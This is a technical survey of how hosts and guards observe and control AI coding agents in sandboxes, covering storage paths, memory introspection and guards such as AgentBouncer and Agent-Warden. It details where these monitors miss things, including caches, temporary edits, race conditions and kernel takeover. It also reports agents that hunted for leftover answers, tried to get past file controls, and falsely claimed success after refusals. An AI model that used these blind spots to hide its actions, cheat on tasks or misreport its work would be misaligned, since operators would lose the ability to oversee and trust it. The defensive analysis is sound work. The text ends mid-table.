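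At first, step 4 changes only the page cache. By default, Linux starts writing changed file data to the disk once they are about 30 seconds old, or earlier if a program calls `fsync` or memory runs short. If the three small writes fall within one 4 KiB page, the host receives that page once and can't tell how many writes there were. The rename in step 5 changes a directory. ext4 records this change in its journal, a log of recent metadata changes that it normally writes to the disk every five seconds. The host can therefore receive the rename well before the edit from step 4.

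The farther a monitor is from the guest, the less information it receives about the guest's disk activity. On DSec, Firecracker receives every disk request that leaves the guest, while the block server behind it receives only the reads that the host's page cache can't serve. 3FS receives even fewer, and only for whole 256 KiB chunks.

### Storage in shared memory

With virtio-pmem and DAX, the guest reads a host file directly from memory, which saves memory when many guests share a base image. The host sees at most a page fault when the guest first touches a page. The fault gives an offset in the host file, but not the name of the guest file stored there. If the host maps 2 MB at a time, one fault covers 512 pages and every small file in them. Writes don't produce requests either, except for a flush when the guest makes its changes durable.

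DSec uses this method only for read-only base images and toolkits. Its hosts therefore have almost no record of which system programs and toolkit files an agent reads, but they do receive the blocks the agent changes on its writable disk.

DAX also works with folders shared through virtio-fs. The guest still has to send requests to a file server on the host to look up, open or rename a file, but it can access the file's contents directly through memory. According to draft text for the virtio standard from OASIS, the group that publishes it, the guest requests a mapping of part of a file into a region called the DAX window, reads it there "without a data transfer", and keeps access until it removes the mapping.

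The host learns from such a request which part of a file the guest can now read, but not whether or how often the guest reads it. Linux maps 2 MiB at a time, so the request for `answers.json` covers the whole file. The edit to `config.py` also happens in the shared memory, so the new contents appear in the host's copy of the file without a write request. If the edit makes the file longer, however, Linux sends an ordinary write request.

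### Shared folders without DAX

Without DAX, the contents travel in requests too. Virtio-fs carries FUSE requests, as OASIS explains. For the first two steps, the server on the host receives something like this:

1. Look up `private` in the shared folder. The server replies with a number for the directory.
2. Look up `answers.json` in that directory. The server replies with a number for the file.
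3. Open the file with that number.
4. Read 6 KB from the start of the opened file.

Only the lookups contain names, so a monitor has to record which number belongs to which file. The guest may reuse a lookup for as long as the server allows. If the guest's own permissions forbid a read, its kernel blocks the open itself and sends no request to the server, so a log on the host may not include every failed attempt. The server can also turn off the guest's open requests to save time, but a server used for monitoring should not do this.

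What happens next depends on the caching mode. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fuse I/O Modes* describes three:

- In write-through mode, the default, the guest can answer repeated reads from its page cache but sends every write to the server at once. The server receives nothing for step 3 and three write requests for step 4.
- In writeback mode, the guest caches writes too. It sends them when a program closes the file or calls `fsync`, or when its kernel flushes old data in the background. The three writes can arrive as one request when the script closes `config.py`.
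- In direct mode, reads and writes bypass the page cache, so the server receives both reads of `answers.json` and all three writes.

The answer in step 3 would change if the script closed `answers.json` and reopened it before the second read. The guest would send the server a new open request. Unless the server let the guest keep its cached data, the guest would discard the data and send the second read too.

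Writeback can also make a log misleading. If a program changes part of a page that the guest hasn't cached, the guest must first fetch the rest of that page, so the server can receive a read request for a file that the program opened only for writing. When Linux later sends the changed page, it marks the request as a delayed write whose file handle is a guess, and omits the user and process that made the change.

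Requests may also arrive out of order, because OASIS's text doesn't guarantee the order of requests within one queue. They still arrive in order if a program waits for each reply before making the next request, as the script does when it closes `config.py` before renaming it. If the script renamed the file while it was still open, the rename could reach the server before the edit.

Direct mode gives the most complete record, but it is slower because each read has to go to the host. It also stops programs from sharing a file's contents through mapped memory, unless the server explicitly permits that. The server sets the mode when it replies to each open request, so it could use direct mode for the protected file and leave the other files cached. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses writeback mode for speed, so its file server receives no repeated reads and gets writes only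 when the guest flushes them.

### gVisor

gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host, and a separate process outside the sandbox, the gofer, provides the files. How much the gofer learns depends on a setting called directfs.

Without directfs, the Sentry is not allowed to open files itself. gVisor's *Filesystem* explains that the Sentry has to ask the gofer to carry out file operations, so the gofer receives the file names when the script opens `answers.json` in step 1, opens `config.py` in step 4 and renames it in step 5. For ordinary files, the gofer normally passes the Sentry a descriptor, which is a handle to the opened file. The Sentry can then read and write through it with its own system calls, so the gofer does not receive the reads in steps 2 and 3 or the writes in step 4.

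With directfs, the gofer gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each mounted directory at the start. The Sentry then opens, reads and renames files by calling the host's kernel directly. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) announced this as gVisor's new default because going through the gofer every time was slow. Metadata lookups became more than twice as fast, the workloads tested took 12% less time, and loading Ruby took 17% less.

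A monitor built into the gofer would therefore miss nearly everything in gVisor's default configuration. A program that traces system calls in the host's kernel would still record the calls and the file names in them. But all the calls come from the Sentry's process, so the trace doesn't show which program in the container caused them.

The host can see less of what the agent does in the root filesystem than in a folder mounted from the host. By default, gVisor puts a writable overlay on top of the root filesystem, stores the changed data in a single hidden file, and keeps the file names in the Sentry's memory. If `config.py` is part of the root filesystem, the edit reaches the host as changed bytes in the hidden file, and the rename doesn't reach it at all. The host can't recover the names from the hidden file either, because it contains no directories. An operator can avoid this by turning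 off the overlay or putting the agent's workspace in a mounted folder, which has no overlay by default.

Caching also affects how many path lookups reach the host. For a mounted folder, the Sentry by default checks its cached directory entries against the host, since other programs may change the files. An operator can declare that only the sandbox uses the folder, which removes most of these checks and makes access faster. For an EROFS image, the Sentry maps the whole image into its memory and reads it without system calls to the host, so even a trace in the host's kernel shows no reads.

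gVisor's *FUSE* describes an alternative in which the operator supplies a file server on the host. gVisor forwards lookups, reads, writes and other operations to it over a pair of connected sockets. The documentation mentions no cache in between, so the server should receive both reads of `answers.json`. One end of the connection begins inside the sandbox, where a program uses it to mount the folder. A trusted startup program should do this and close its descriptor before the agent runs. Otherwise the agent could write its own messages to the server.

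### The script on each storage path

The table assumes that the caches start empty and that guests on virtio-blk and virtio-pmem use ext4. For gVisor, the files are in a folder mounted from the host except where noted. The column for the edit covers only the writes, since opening `config.py` leaves the same kind of trace as opening `answers.json`. The table omits step 6 because the kernel that handles the script's system calls keeps the temporary file in memory, so using it causes no storage request on any of these paths. Only a guest with swap space might write part of the file to a disk.

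| Storage path | Open `answers.json` | First read | Second read | Edit `config.py` | Rename it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| virtio-blk | reads of directory and inode blocks | block numbers | nothing | block numbers and data, later | changed journal and directory blocks, later |
| virtio-pmem with DAX | at most page faults | at most page faults | nothing | at most page faults and a flush | at most page faults and a flush |
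| virtio-fs with DAX | name | part of the file to map, then at most page faults | nothing | part of the file to map, but no write request unless it grows | both names |
| virtio-fs, write-through | name | file and position | nothing | each write at once | both names |
| virtio-fs, writeback | name | file and position | nothing | merged writes, at close or earlier | both names |
| virtio-fs, direct | name | file and position | file and position | each write at once | both names |
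| gVisor, gofer without directfs | name, to the gofer | system call by the Sentry | system call by the Sentry | system calls by the Sentry | both names, to the gofer |
| gVisor with directfs | system calls by the Sentry, with the name | system call by the Sentry | system call by the Sentry | system calls by the Sentry | system call by the Sentry, with both names |
| gVisor, default root overlay | system calls by the Sentry, with the name | system call by the Sentry | system call by the Sentry | changed bytes in one hidden file | nothing |
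| gVisor, external FUSE server | name | file and position | file and position | write requests | both names |

On most of these paths, an empty log is therefore weak evidence that the agent left the protected file alone, because the data may already have been in a cache.

### What the guest can falsify

On a microVM, the guest's kernel fills in every field of every request, so an agent that takes over the kernel can change them. But if the guest requests sector 650,000, the host returns the data from that sector, so a false number only gets the agent different data. The same applies to the file and position in a FUSE read and to the names in a rename. A log of these fields is therefore a correct record of what the host returned and changed.

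The user, group and process numbers in a FUSE request are different because they only describe the caller. Abdollahi and colleagues call them claims made by the guest's kernel. If the kernel enters another process's number, the server returns the same data, but the log attributes the request to the wrong program. If the server uses these numbers to grant access, false ones can also let the agent read another user's files. Even correct numbers identify only the process that made the system call, and the agent may have got another program to make it.

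The host can use its own clock to record when a request arrived. The guest sets the timestamps stored with files on a virtual disk, and a program can change a file's modification time to almost any value without attacking the kernel.

An agent can also hide a read among thousands of others. With administrator rights and enough memory, it could read the whole disk once, and its later reads would then come from the page cache. The host would see a request for every block, including those of `answers.json`, but could not tell which file the agent wanted. A harmless search through every directory leaves much the same record.

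In gVisor, the Sentry acts as the guest's kernel. If the agent compromises the Sentry, its information about users and processes is no longer reliable. The host can still use the system calls recorded by its own kernel to see which files the Sentry opened.

### Rebuilding file names from blocks

Block numbers don't have to stay anonymous. The host has the virtual disk and can interpret its filesystem as the guest does. For ext4, this takes five steps:

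1. The host reads the superblock, which is at a fixed position and describes the layout of the disk.
2. Starting from the root directory, it reads the names in each directory and the inode number next to each name.
3. It reads each inode to find the blocks that contain the file's data.
4. It reverses this list, so that it can look up a block and get the file.
5. It updates the list whenever the guest writes to a directory or an inode.

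When the guest requests sector 650,000, the host divides by eight to get block 81,250, looks that block up in a list, and finds that it belongs to `private/answers.json`. At 8 bytes per block, the list for a 5 GiB disk takes 10 MiB, or about 8 GB for 800 guests. Storing ranges of blocks instead would take much less.

The result is less precise for metadata, because one 4 KiB block holds 16 inodes of the usual 256 bytes. A request for that block doesn't show which of the 16 files the guest looked up. On DSec, the host would also have to combine several disks, because only the guest merges them into one file tree. A file the agent sees at one path may be on a base image, a toolkit disk or the writable disk.

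The host takes longer to match a write to a file when the file is new. ext4 normally writes a new file's data before the metadata that assigns blocks to the file, so the host receives data for a block that its list still shows as free, and can identify the file only later. A monitor can add the name to its log afterwards, but a guard that has to decide whether to allow the write can't wait for the metadata, because the guest sends it only once the write is complete.

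A file's contents can also end up under another file's name. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files in its containers, one agent tried to get around the restriction with a system call that exchanges the data blocks of two files on XFS. Huang and colleagues report that the purpose was to read the protected contents through a different file. The attempt damaged the filesystem's metadata and forced the filesystem to shut down. If such an exchange succeeded on a virtual disk, a log of file names would show an ordinary read of an unprotected file. The block numbers would still be those of the protected data, so the host should keep a record of which blocks held that data before the exchange.

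The list is also reliable only if the guest follows ext4's rules. A compromised kernel could store data in blocks that the filesystem marks as free, and the host could not match them to a file. The agent could also write malformed metadata to exploit a flaw in the program that interprets the disk. Firecracker's designers kept filesystem code away from guests for this reason, so an operator should run that program without privileges, preferably in a separate virtual machine.

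### Comparing saved disks

Following every block request takes constant work. An operator can instead wait until the platform saves the disk, then mount the saved copy and the previous one read-only in a separate virtual machine and look for files that are new, missing or different. With incremental snapshots such as DSec's, the new layer contains only changed blocks, so the comparison can focus on the files that use them.

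For the script, the comparison shows that `config.py` is gone and that `settings.py` has the inode number `config.py` had, but different contents. The script probably edited the file and renamed it. Many text editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the original, which changes the inode number even though the user sees the same file. The comparison should check file contents as well as sizes and times, since a program can change a file and then restore its old modification time.

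This is good evidence of what the agent left behind. If an operator wants to know whether the final solution changed the project's tests, it hardly needs anything else. But the comparison leaves out much of how the agent got there:

- **Reads.** Reading `answers.json` doesn't change its contents. Linux does store the time of the last access, but by default it updates this only if the file has changed since the last recorded access or if that access was at least a day ago. An administrator in the guest can turn it off.
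- **Temporary changes.** If the agent creates and deletes a file between two snapshots, neither of them contains it. The agent could also weaken a test, run it and restore the original text, and the saved disks would be identical in this respect.
- **Order.** The comparison can't show whether the edit came before the rename.
- **The responsible process.** A new file has an owner, but many programs may run as that user.
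- **Encrypted contents.** If the agent encrypts a copy of the answers before saving it, the host finds a new file full of seemingly random data. If the guest encrypts the whole disk, the host can't read the file names either.

More frequent snapshots reduce some of these gaps. With a snapshot after every tool call, the host can match each change to one command, as long as the guest writes its cached data to disk before each snapshot. Otherwise an edit may not appear until the snapshot after the next command. The host still can't see changes that are made and undone within a single command, and the whole script in the example could be one command.

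Deleted files sometimes leave data in free blocks, because ext4 doesn't normally erase a file's contents when a program deletes it. This data can also be evidence, but it may belong to a much older file, and the guest can overwrite or discard the blocks at any time. The file in `/dev/shm` never had any blocks on the disk.

### Reading the guest's memory

Most of the information missing from the disk is in the guest's memory, which the host can normally read in full. In 2003, Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum gave the name "virtual machine introspection" to inspecting a virtual machine from outside. Their system, Livewire, examined memory, registers and devices to look for intruders. In one test, it compared the processes that the guest's own tools listed with those it found in memory. If a process appeared only in memory, an intruder had probably hidden it.

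The host finds bytes in that memory, while the operator wants to know about processes and files. This difference is the semantic gap. To find out which files a Linux process has open, the host has to reconstruct several of the kernel's data structures:

1. It reads the virtual processor's registers to find the page tables, which show where each address is in physical memory.
2. It finds the kernel's list of processes, using the symbol table for that version of the kernel and correcting for the random address at which the kernel started.
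3. In each process's record, it looks up the number and name of the process and follows a pointer to its table of open files.
4. From each open file, it follows further pointers to the file's name and its parent directories.

If the host did this during step 2 of the script, it would find the process and the path to `answers.json`. During step 6, it could find the temporary file in `/dev/shm` and read its contents, which it couldn't see through any storage path.

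If a program on the host looks for a process's name 16 bytes away from where the guest's kernel stores it, the program will read something else, possibly without an error. The positions depend on the kernel's version and build options. An agent platform usually supplies the guest's kernel, so it can keep the debugging information that lists them. If the agent takes over the kernel, this information is no longer enough, because the agent could remove a process from the list that the host reads while the process keeps running.

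Timing is just as difficult. The script may finish in a few milliseconds, so a host that examines the guest once a second will probably miss it. The host can instead have the processor stop the guest at every system call. Belotti found that importing PyTorch takes 26,000 system calls, so if each stop took 20 microseconds, the import would take about half a second longer. The host also has to pause the guest while following the pointers, or the kernel may change them halfway through.

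An operator could take longer to inspect memory that the platform has already saved. DSec, for example, writes the guest's memory and processor state to files when it pauses a microVM, and examining these files wouldn't delay the agent any further. Like a saved disk, they show the guest at only one moment. They may contain remains of the deleted temporary file, because Linux doesn't necessarily erase memory when it frees it. Free-page reporting removes some of this evidence, because the host discards the contents of the reported pages.

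### Confidential virtual machines

Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture let a processor run a virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read. In Arm's design, as Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, the host still allocates memory and schedules the virtual processors. Trusted firmware manages the page tables that control access to the guest's memory, and the hardware protects that memory and the processor state from the host. Introspection then fails at its first step, because the host cannot read the guest's registers or page tables.

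The host can still provide a disk. The guest shares a small part of its memory with the host to exchange disk requests, so the host can see block numbers, sizes and times, such as when the guest writes 4 KiB to a certain block. But a guest that doesn't trust the host will usually encrypt its data before writing it. Without the key, the host can't recover file names or compare the files on two saved disks.

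Chip makers designed this protection for customers who don't want a cloud provider to read their data. But it also shuts out the guard that an operator runs on the host to supervise an agent. Airlock addresses this by putting the guard in a second confidential virtual machine that serves the agent's files.

An operator could also place a monitor inside the agent's virtual machine. The hardware can produce a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software the machine started with. The report would prove that the monitor was part of that software, but not that the agent has left it intact since.

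## Guards that check commands and system calls

A guard that works from disk requests has to reconstruct what the agent did, often too late to stop it. Operators can also place a guard in the harness, where it checks each tool call before the sandbox receives it, or in the guest's kernel, where it checks each file a program tries to open.

### Checking tool calls in the harness

A harness outside the sandbox receives every tool call as structured text before passing it on. If the agent changes `config.py` with a file-editing tool, the call contains the path and the new contents, and the guard can check both against its rules. For example, it can block changes to the project's tests or hold a change to a deployment file until a person approves it.

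Such a guard gets much less information from the six-step script that reads `private/answers.json`. The tool call may be only `python3 tidy.py`, which names none of the files the script uses. The guard could read the script first, but the script may choose its files while it runs, or start other programs. A build command such as `make` runs whatever the build file lists, and a test command can run any code in the repository. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reports an average of about 28,000 operations that needed a decision per software-repair task, even though the agent was limited to 40 turns.

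Even a path in a tool call may not name the file that a write will change. `notes.txt` may be a symbolic link, a file that points to another one. The guard then checks the name `notes.txt`, but the write changes the file behind the link. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examines fifteen ways protected research code could reach a coding agent. Rules that matched file and command names did not cover most of them, and five remained open even with the harness's sandbox on. Roy worked out most of this from the rules and their documentation and tested only two of the fifteen.

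### Combining a tool-call guard with a sandbox

A sandbox's own restrictions apply when a program tries to use a file or the network, so they work with different information. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, compare the two:

| Tool call | What the guard can check | What the sandbox can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | the path in the call | the file that the path leads to |
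| Write a file | the path in the call | whether the file is on a writable mount |
| Send a web request | the service's name and the contents | the network destination |
| Run a shell command | the text of the command | its access to mounted files and the network |

Singh and Srinivasa tested both on small repository tasks with an agent that used a local open-weight model. In the attack tasks, a README or another file contained instructions to change a protected file or to send a secret from the project's settings to a server. The guard had rules for protected paths and approved services. The sandbox made the protected files read-only and had no network connection, which also blocked legitimate uploads. Some configurations therefore added a mediator, a program on the host that sent any request the guard had approved. They measured harm from the final files and the requests that reached the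 servers, because a guard's log may record a block even if the data got out another way.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Harmless tasks completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
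| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every task that needed an upload failed. The mediator made uploads work again but also sent out secrets, because the guard approved the destination without checking the request's contents. The check for secrets refused any request that included a complete line from the settings file, but it failed in the larger test when the agent sent a secret's value without the name in front of it.

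For files, the combination worked better. In the larger test, the guard alone missed two changes to protected files, but the sandbox's read-only mounts stopped such changes. In a separate test, the agent tried to write to protected files through an alias. The writes succeeded with the guard alone but failed in every configuration that included the sandbox.

Singh and Srinivasa also tried a stricter rule that allowed only one exact public message. It stopped both attack runs but also rejected both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written the line break in a different form. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message, so a harness should report refusals itself. When Singh and Srinivasa changed the rule to accept either form of line break, the legitimate uploads went through and the attacks still failed.

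A guard that uses a language model as a judge can also fail because the judge runs out of tokens before it gives a verdict. In a follow-up with the guard SafeAgents, 18 suspicious calls reached the judge. The guard got no valid verdict on 12 of them and blocked those by default. When Singh and Srinivasa repeated the same requests, the judge failed on the same 12, each time reaching its limit of 256 tokens before it finished. With a limit of 2,048, it returned a verdict on all 18.

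These results come from one model on tasks that the researchers wrote and ran twice each. The two harmful runs in the last row were of the same task. Even if none of 36 runs caused harm, the true rate of harm on these tasks could still be about 8%.

### File rules in the guest's kernel

Every program, whether a shell, a compiler or a test, has to go through the kernel to open a file. A guard in the kernel can therefore block the script from opening `answers.json`, even if the file's data are already in the page cache. It can also block the creation of the temporary file in `/dev/shm`, which the host never receives. The kernel checks the usual file permissions at this point too, but they depend on the user account, and root, the administrator account, can bypass them. Linux has additional access controls that also apply to root.

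A process can use Landlock to give up some of its own rights, and it needs no administrator rights to do so (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A policy grants rights, such as opening files for reading or creating directories, to a folder and everything below it. The restrictions also apply to any processes the restricted one starts later, according to CS50's *Landlock*, a copy of the Linux manual page. The guest daemon could therefore restrict each shell before running the agent's command in it, and every program in a build would then have the same limits as the shell that started it. Because a right to a folder covers everything inside, the answers are easiest to protect outside the project folder.

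*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that uses Landlock for all rules that stay the same during a run, such as which folders the agent may read. The kernel applies these rules without calling another program. Landlock's features depend on the kernel version, and Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later. It does not start on an older kernel, so that the operator doesn't unknowingly get a weaker policy. The microVM guests in DeepSeek's tests ran Linux 6.1, so Sandlock would not run in them.

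AppArmor lets an administrator restrict which files a program may use, and how, by loading a profile into the kernel. DeepSeek uses it against agents that search the guest daemon's logs for leftover answers. According to Huang and colleagues, the profiles control which sockets and files, including those logs, the agents' processes may use, even when those processes run as root. One agent damaged a filesystem while trying to get around these controls.

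AppArmor covers only some ways to cheat. Agents also used package servers they could reach to look for existing solutions outside their sandboxes. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final result can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

File rules also don't stop an agent from causing damage with operations it is allowed to perform. On DSec, one command produced endless output without needing any forbidden file, and the guest daemon's recording of that output grew to tens of gigabytes. A limit on the recording's size would help more than another path rule.

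### When a file changes after the check

Landlock and AppArmor enforce rules that someone wrote in advance. If a guard has to consider the agent's current task, it needs a way to pass the decision to another program. Linux provides one through seccomp, a kernel feature for filtering system calls. A seccomp filter can't read the name of the file a program wants to open, because the system call contains only the memory address where the name is stored. But it can have the kernel hold the call and notify a supervisor process, which can read the name:

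1. A program asks to open `notes.txt`, and the kernel pauses the thread that made the request.
2. The supervisor reads the name from the program's memory, decides that the file is harmless and tells the kernel to continue.
3. The kernel reads the name from the program's memory again and opens that file.

Between the second and third steps, another thread in the program can change the name, and the kernel then opens a file that the supervisor never checked. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes this weakness as a "time-of-check, time-of-use race" that occurs when the supervisor lets the original call continue. It warns that the mechanism is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". The mechanism is mainly meant to let a privileged supervisor carry out operations for a program that lacks the rights to do so.

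Another process can also replace a file without changing its name. This affects guards in the harness even more, because a tool call may run seconds after the guard checks it. If a background process replaces a script after the guard inspects it, the sandbox runs code that the guard has not inspected.

A supervisor can avoid the race by opening the file itself, checking the file it opened, and passing that open file to the program. The name is looked up only once, so changing it afterwards has no effect. Sandlock's supervisor similarly carries out some network requests for the program. Landlock and AppArmor avoid the race because the kernel checks the file it has just looked up, within the same system call.

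### AgentBouncer: judging each access by the task

Joos and Pradel built AgentBouncer to ask a language model whether an access fits the agent's task. In their setup, the agent's tools run in a container, and the harness and AgentBouncer run outside it. The kernel holds system calls that involve files, processes or the network until AgentBouncer has decided on them. For each access, AgentBouncer goes through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

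1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same access in this run.
2. It checks a list of 60 rules that allow common operations, such as reading system libraries.
3. It checks whether the model has already allowed this kind of access to everything in a folder that contains the file.
4. It asks the model, which receives the task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation of that call.

The model assesses how necessary and how safe the access is. It always refuses an unsafe access, and the less necessary an access appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. For example, the model lets the agent add a line to the shell's startup file if the task is to add a folder to the shell's search path, but not if the task is to update a README. When the model refuses an access, the program gets an ordinary permission error, and AgentBouncer adds a note about the refusal to the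 tool's output.

An average task required 28,167 decisions, and the first three steps left only about eight of them to the model. If the model had made them all, a task would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13. With all four steps, AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by $0.0036, or 38%.

Joos and Pradel tested it with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and added 85 attack goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing credentials. They tried each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks: an instruction in the prompt, a tool that secretly did more than it claimed, a planted script, and malicious code in the repository that ran with its tests. The last two columns below come from runs without an attack.

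| Guard | Method | Successful attacks | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec | compares tool calls with fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift | compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | has a model classify tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel | judges system events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
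| AgentBouncer | judges system calls before they run | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Drift missed every attack that used a planted script, a malicious tool or the repository's tests, because the tool calls looked ordinary. AgentSpec stopped many of these only because one of its rules blocked all use of Python, which also kept the agent from testing its own work. AgentSentinel monitors what programs do, but ends a process only after judging an operation that has already happened. In 24 attacks the damage was complete by then, and 37 others had a partial effect.

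Without its language model, AgentBouncer stopped all the attacks, but the agent solved only 8.2% of the tasks because the fixed rules did not let it change the source code. Broader rules would allow such changes, but they would also allow some that are harmful in other tasks.

Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer did something that was not clearly malicious by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Reading `answers.json` is similar, so an operator who wants to protect it should add a fixed rule. AgentBouncer also doesn't show the model what a program wants to write, so it allowed five of 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's startup file. Attacks that could influence the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others, because the model also reads that description.

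Reusing decisions creates another gap between check and use. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then changes the script, AgentBouncer allows the new version without asking the model again. The new version's own system calls still need approval, which limits the damage. Two of the successful attacks worked because of reused decisions, one of which allowed reads of everything in a system folder. AgentBouncer appears to use seccomp's notifications, and Joos and Pradel do not list the race over file names among its limitations.

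They also assume that the agent may make mistakes or be manipulated but is not itself malicious. The agents on DSec that searched for answers and then tried to get around the file controls are a harder case. Some might write a plausible explanation for each access, which AgentBouncer's model would take into account.

### Agent-Warden: tracing files back to the agent

A guard may refuse no operation at all and still be useful if it records which files an agent has influenced. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, do this with eBPF programs, the type of small program that DSec uses inside the kernel to filter network traffic. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and passes the mark on:

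- A process that a marked process starts gets the mark.
- A file that a marked process writes to gets it too.
- A process that reads from a marked file is marked from then on.
- When a marked process ends, its parent process gets the mark.

The mark is attached to the file's inode, so it remains when the script renames `config.py` to `settings.py`. If a scheduled backup reads `settings.py` an hour later, Agent-Warden can connect the backup to the agent, even though the agent didn't start it. A log of tool calls would not show this connection.

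Cui and colleagues tested such a chain, in which an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated process on the same machine read it later. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, missed everything after the file left the agent's program. All the runs used the same prepared script, so they show that the method works repeatedly but don't test it against an agent that tries to avoid it. In a separate stress test with many short processes and file operations, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

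It does not record files that programs access through mapped memory, or reads and writes through io_uring. The marks are only in the kernel's memory, so they disappear when the kernel drops an unused inode or the machine restarts. A disk-only snapshot would also lose them. The rule for parent processes can produce false links, because a parent gets the mark even if it ignores what its child did. An operator can use the record to decide what to inspect, but it doesn't prove that data passed from one program to another.

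### What happens if the agent controls the kernel

All the guards in this section that check file accesses depend on the kernel that carries them out. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent has not compromised the kernel, as do Cui and colleagues. An agent that controlled the kernel could switch off Landlock and AppArmor, stop the kernel from sending system calls to a supervisor, or delete the marks on files. It could also read the files directly, without making a system call that a guard could check.

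How serious this is depends on the type of sandbox. A container's kernel is outside the container, so root in the container doesn't necessarily have permission to change the kernel's rules. A microVM otherwise isolates the agent better, but the kernel that enforces the file rules runs inside the agent's own virtual machine. If the platform gives the agent unrestricted root rights there, the agent may be able to remove some of the rules without exploiting a vulnerability.

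Agents already trigger kernel flaws by accident. One example is the text search that crashed a kernel on DSec. Huang and colleagues report another, in which an agent given a security task was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine but ran the commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. Crashing a kernel is much less than controlling it, but a crash shows that an agent's commands can reach faulty kernel code. Huang and colleagues say that their access controls are not a general defence against kernel flaws.

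The guest daemon has the same problem. If the daemon sets each shell's rules or collects a monitor's records, an agent that takes it over can weaken those rules or falsify those records. On DSec, AppArmor limits the agent's access to the daemon's files and sockets, so the daemon's protection again depends on the kernel. On platforms that run the harness inside the guest, an agent could tamper with the harness's tool-call guard in the same way.

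Operators can limit the loss by having the guest send its records to the host immediately. An agent that later takes control can't change the records stored there, although it can falsify new ones. Having the host make the decisions helps less, because the guest's kernel still has to submit each request and carry out the answer. A file rule can hold after the agent controls that kernel only if a separate machine makes the decision and keeps the file's data until it has allowed the access.

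## Guards that serve the files from outside

An operator can protect some files without making any decisions while the agent works. If `private/answers.json` isn't on any disk the sandbox can reach, the agent can't read it from disk, even if it takes over the guest's kernel. The host can also enforce read-only disks, keep credentials outside the sandbox and hold the agent's results for review, all without relying on that kernel.

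### Controls that do not depend on the guest

Leaving a file out of the sandbox gives the strongest guarantee that the agent can't read it. In training, the operator can keep the answers and the final tests on another machine and copy the agent's solution there for grading. *Tracekit Box* describes a system of the same name that fills its workspace disk from a git repository but omits the `.git` folder and files that usually hold credentials, such as `.env` files and SSH keys. The agent then can't search the project's history, and a program that reads its settings from `.env` fails until someone supplies a harmless version. Leaving a file out isn't enough if another copy is in an older image layer or on a package server the agent can reach.

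The VMM rejects every write request to a read-only disk. This is stronger than mounting a writable disk read-only inside the guest, because an agent that controls the kernel can change how the guest mounts it. For shared folders, the file server virtiofsd has an option that blocks writes from the guest. Both methods protect only the host's copy. A compromised kernel can alter the data in its own page cache, so the guest's programs may run changed tests while the originals stay intact. To get a reliable result, an operator should therefore rerun the tests in a fresh sandbox. Read-only files are inconvenient mainly because many tools write next to the files they read, so they need a writable layer on top.

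To keep a credential outside the sandbox, the operator gives the agent a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to GitHub, for example, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real token. Tracekit Box does this only for specified servers and in one specified header. It also removes the token from responses, in case the server sends it back. The proxy has to decrypt these connections, which breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. An agent that controls the guest's kernel still can't read the token, but it can use the token for any request the proxy permits, including deleting a repository if the token allows that.

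With a reviewed export, the agent works on a copy, and the user's own files don't change until someone approves the result. A compromised kernel can produce any result, but the reviewer sees exactly what the host would write. The user has to wait for the edits, though, and can still approve a harmful change by mistake.

### SideKernel: sharing files with less effort

Many developers give up some of this protection for convenience. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Only 26 were running their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never done so. Of the 33 who had ever used one, seven said that sharing files with the host was hard or slow. Prasakis recruited the respondents informally, partly through his own professional network, and a third worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among other developers.

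SideKernel, which Prasakis built for Macs, runs the agent in a microVM and shares the current folder with it for reading and writing. The agent can therefore read, change or destroy anything in that folder. Prasakis accepts this risk because developers expect a coding agent to work on their files directly. To access a file elsewhere on the Mac, the agent has to make a request, which the user approves outside the sandbox.

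Prasakis compared file sharing in five microVM sandboxes using nine tests. All five let host and guest read, create and delete files in the shared folder. They also assigned new files to the right owner, followed symbolic links and delivered a 10 GB file intact. None notified a program in the guest when someone edited a file on the host, so a development server that reloads after each edit may not notice the change. The sandboxes differed in the other four tests:

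| Test | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox | SmolVM | Shuru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
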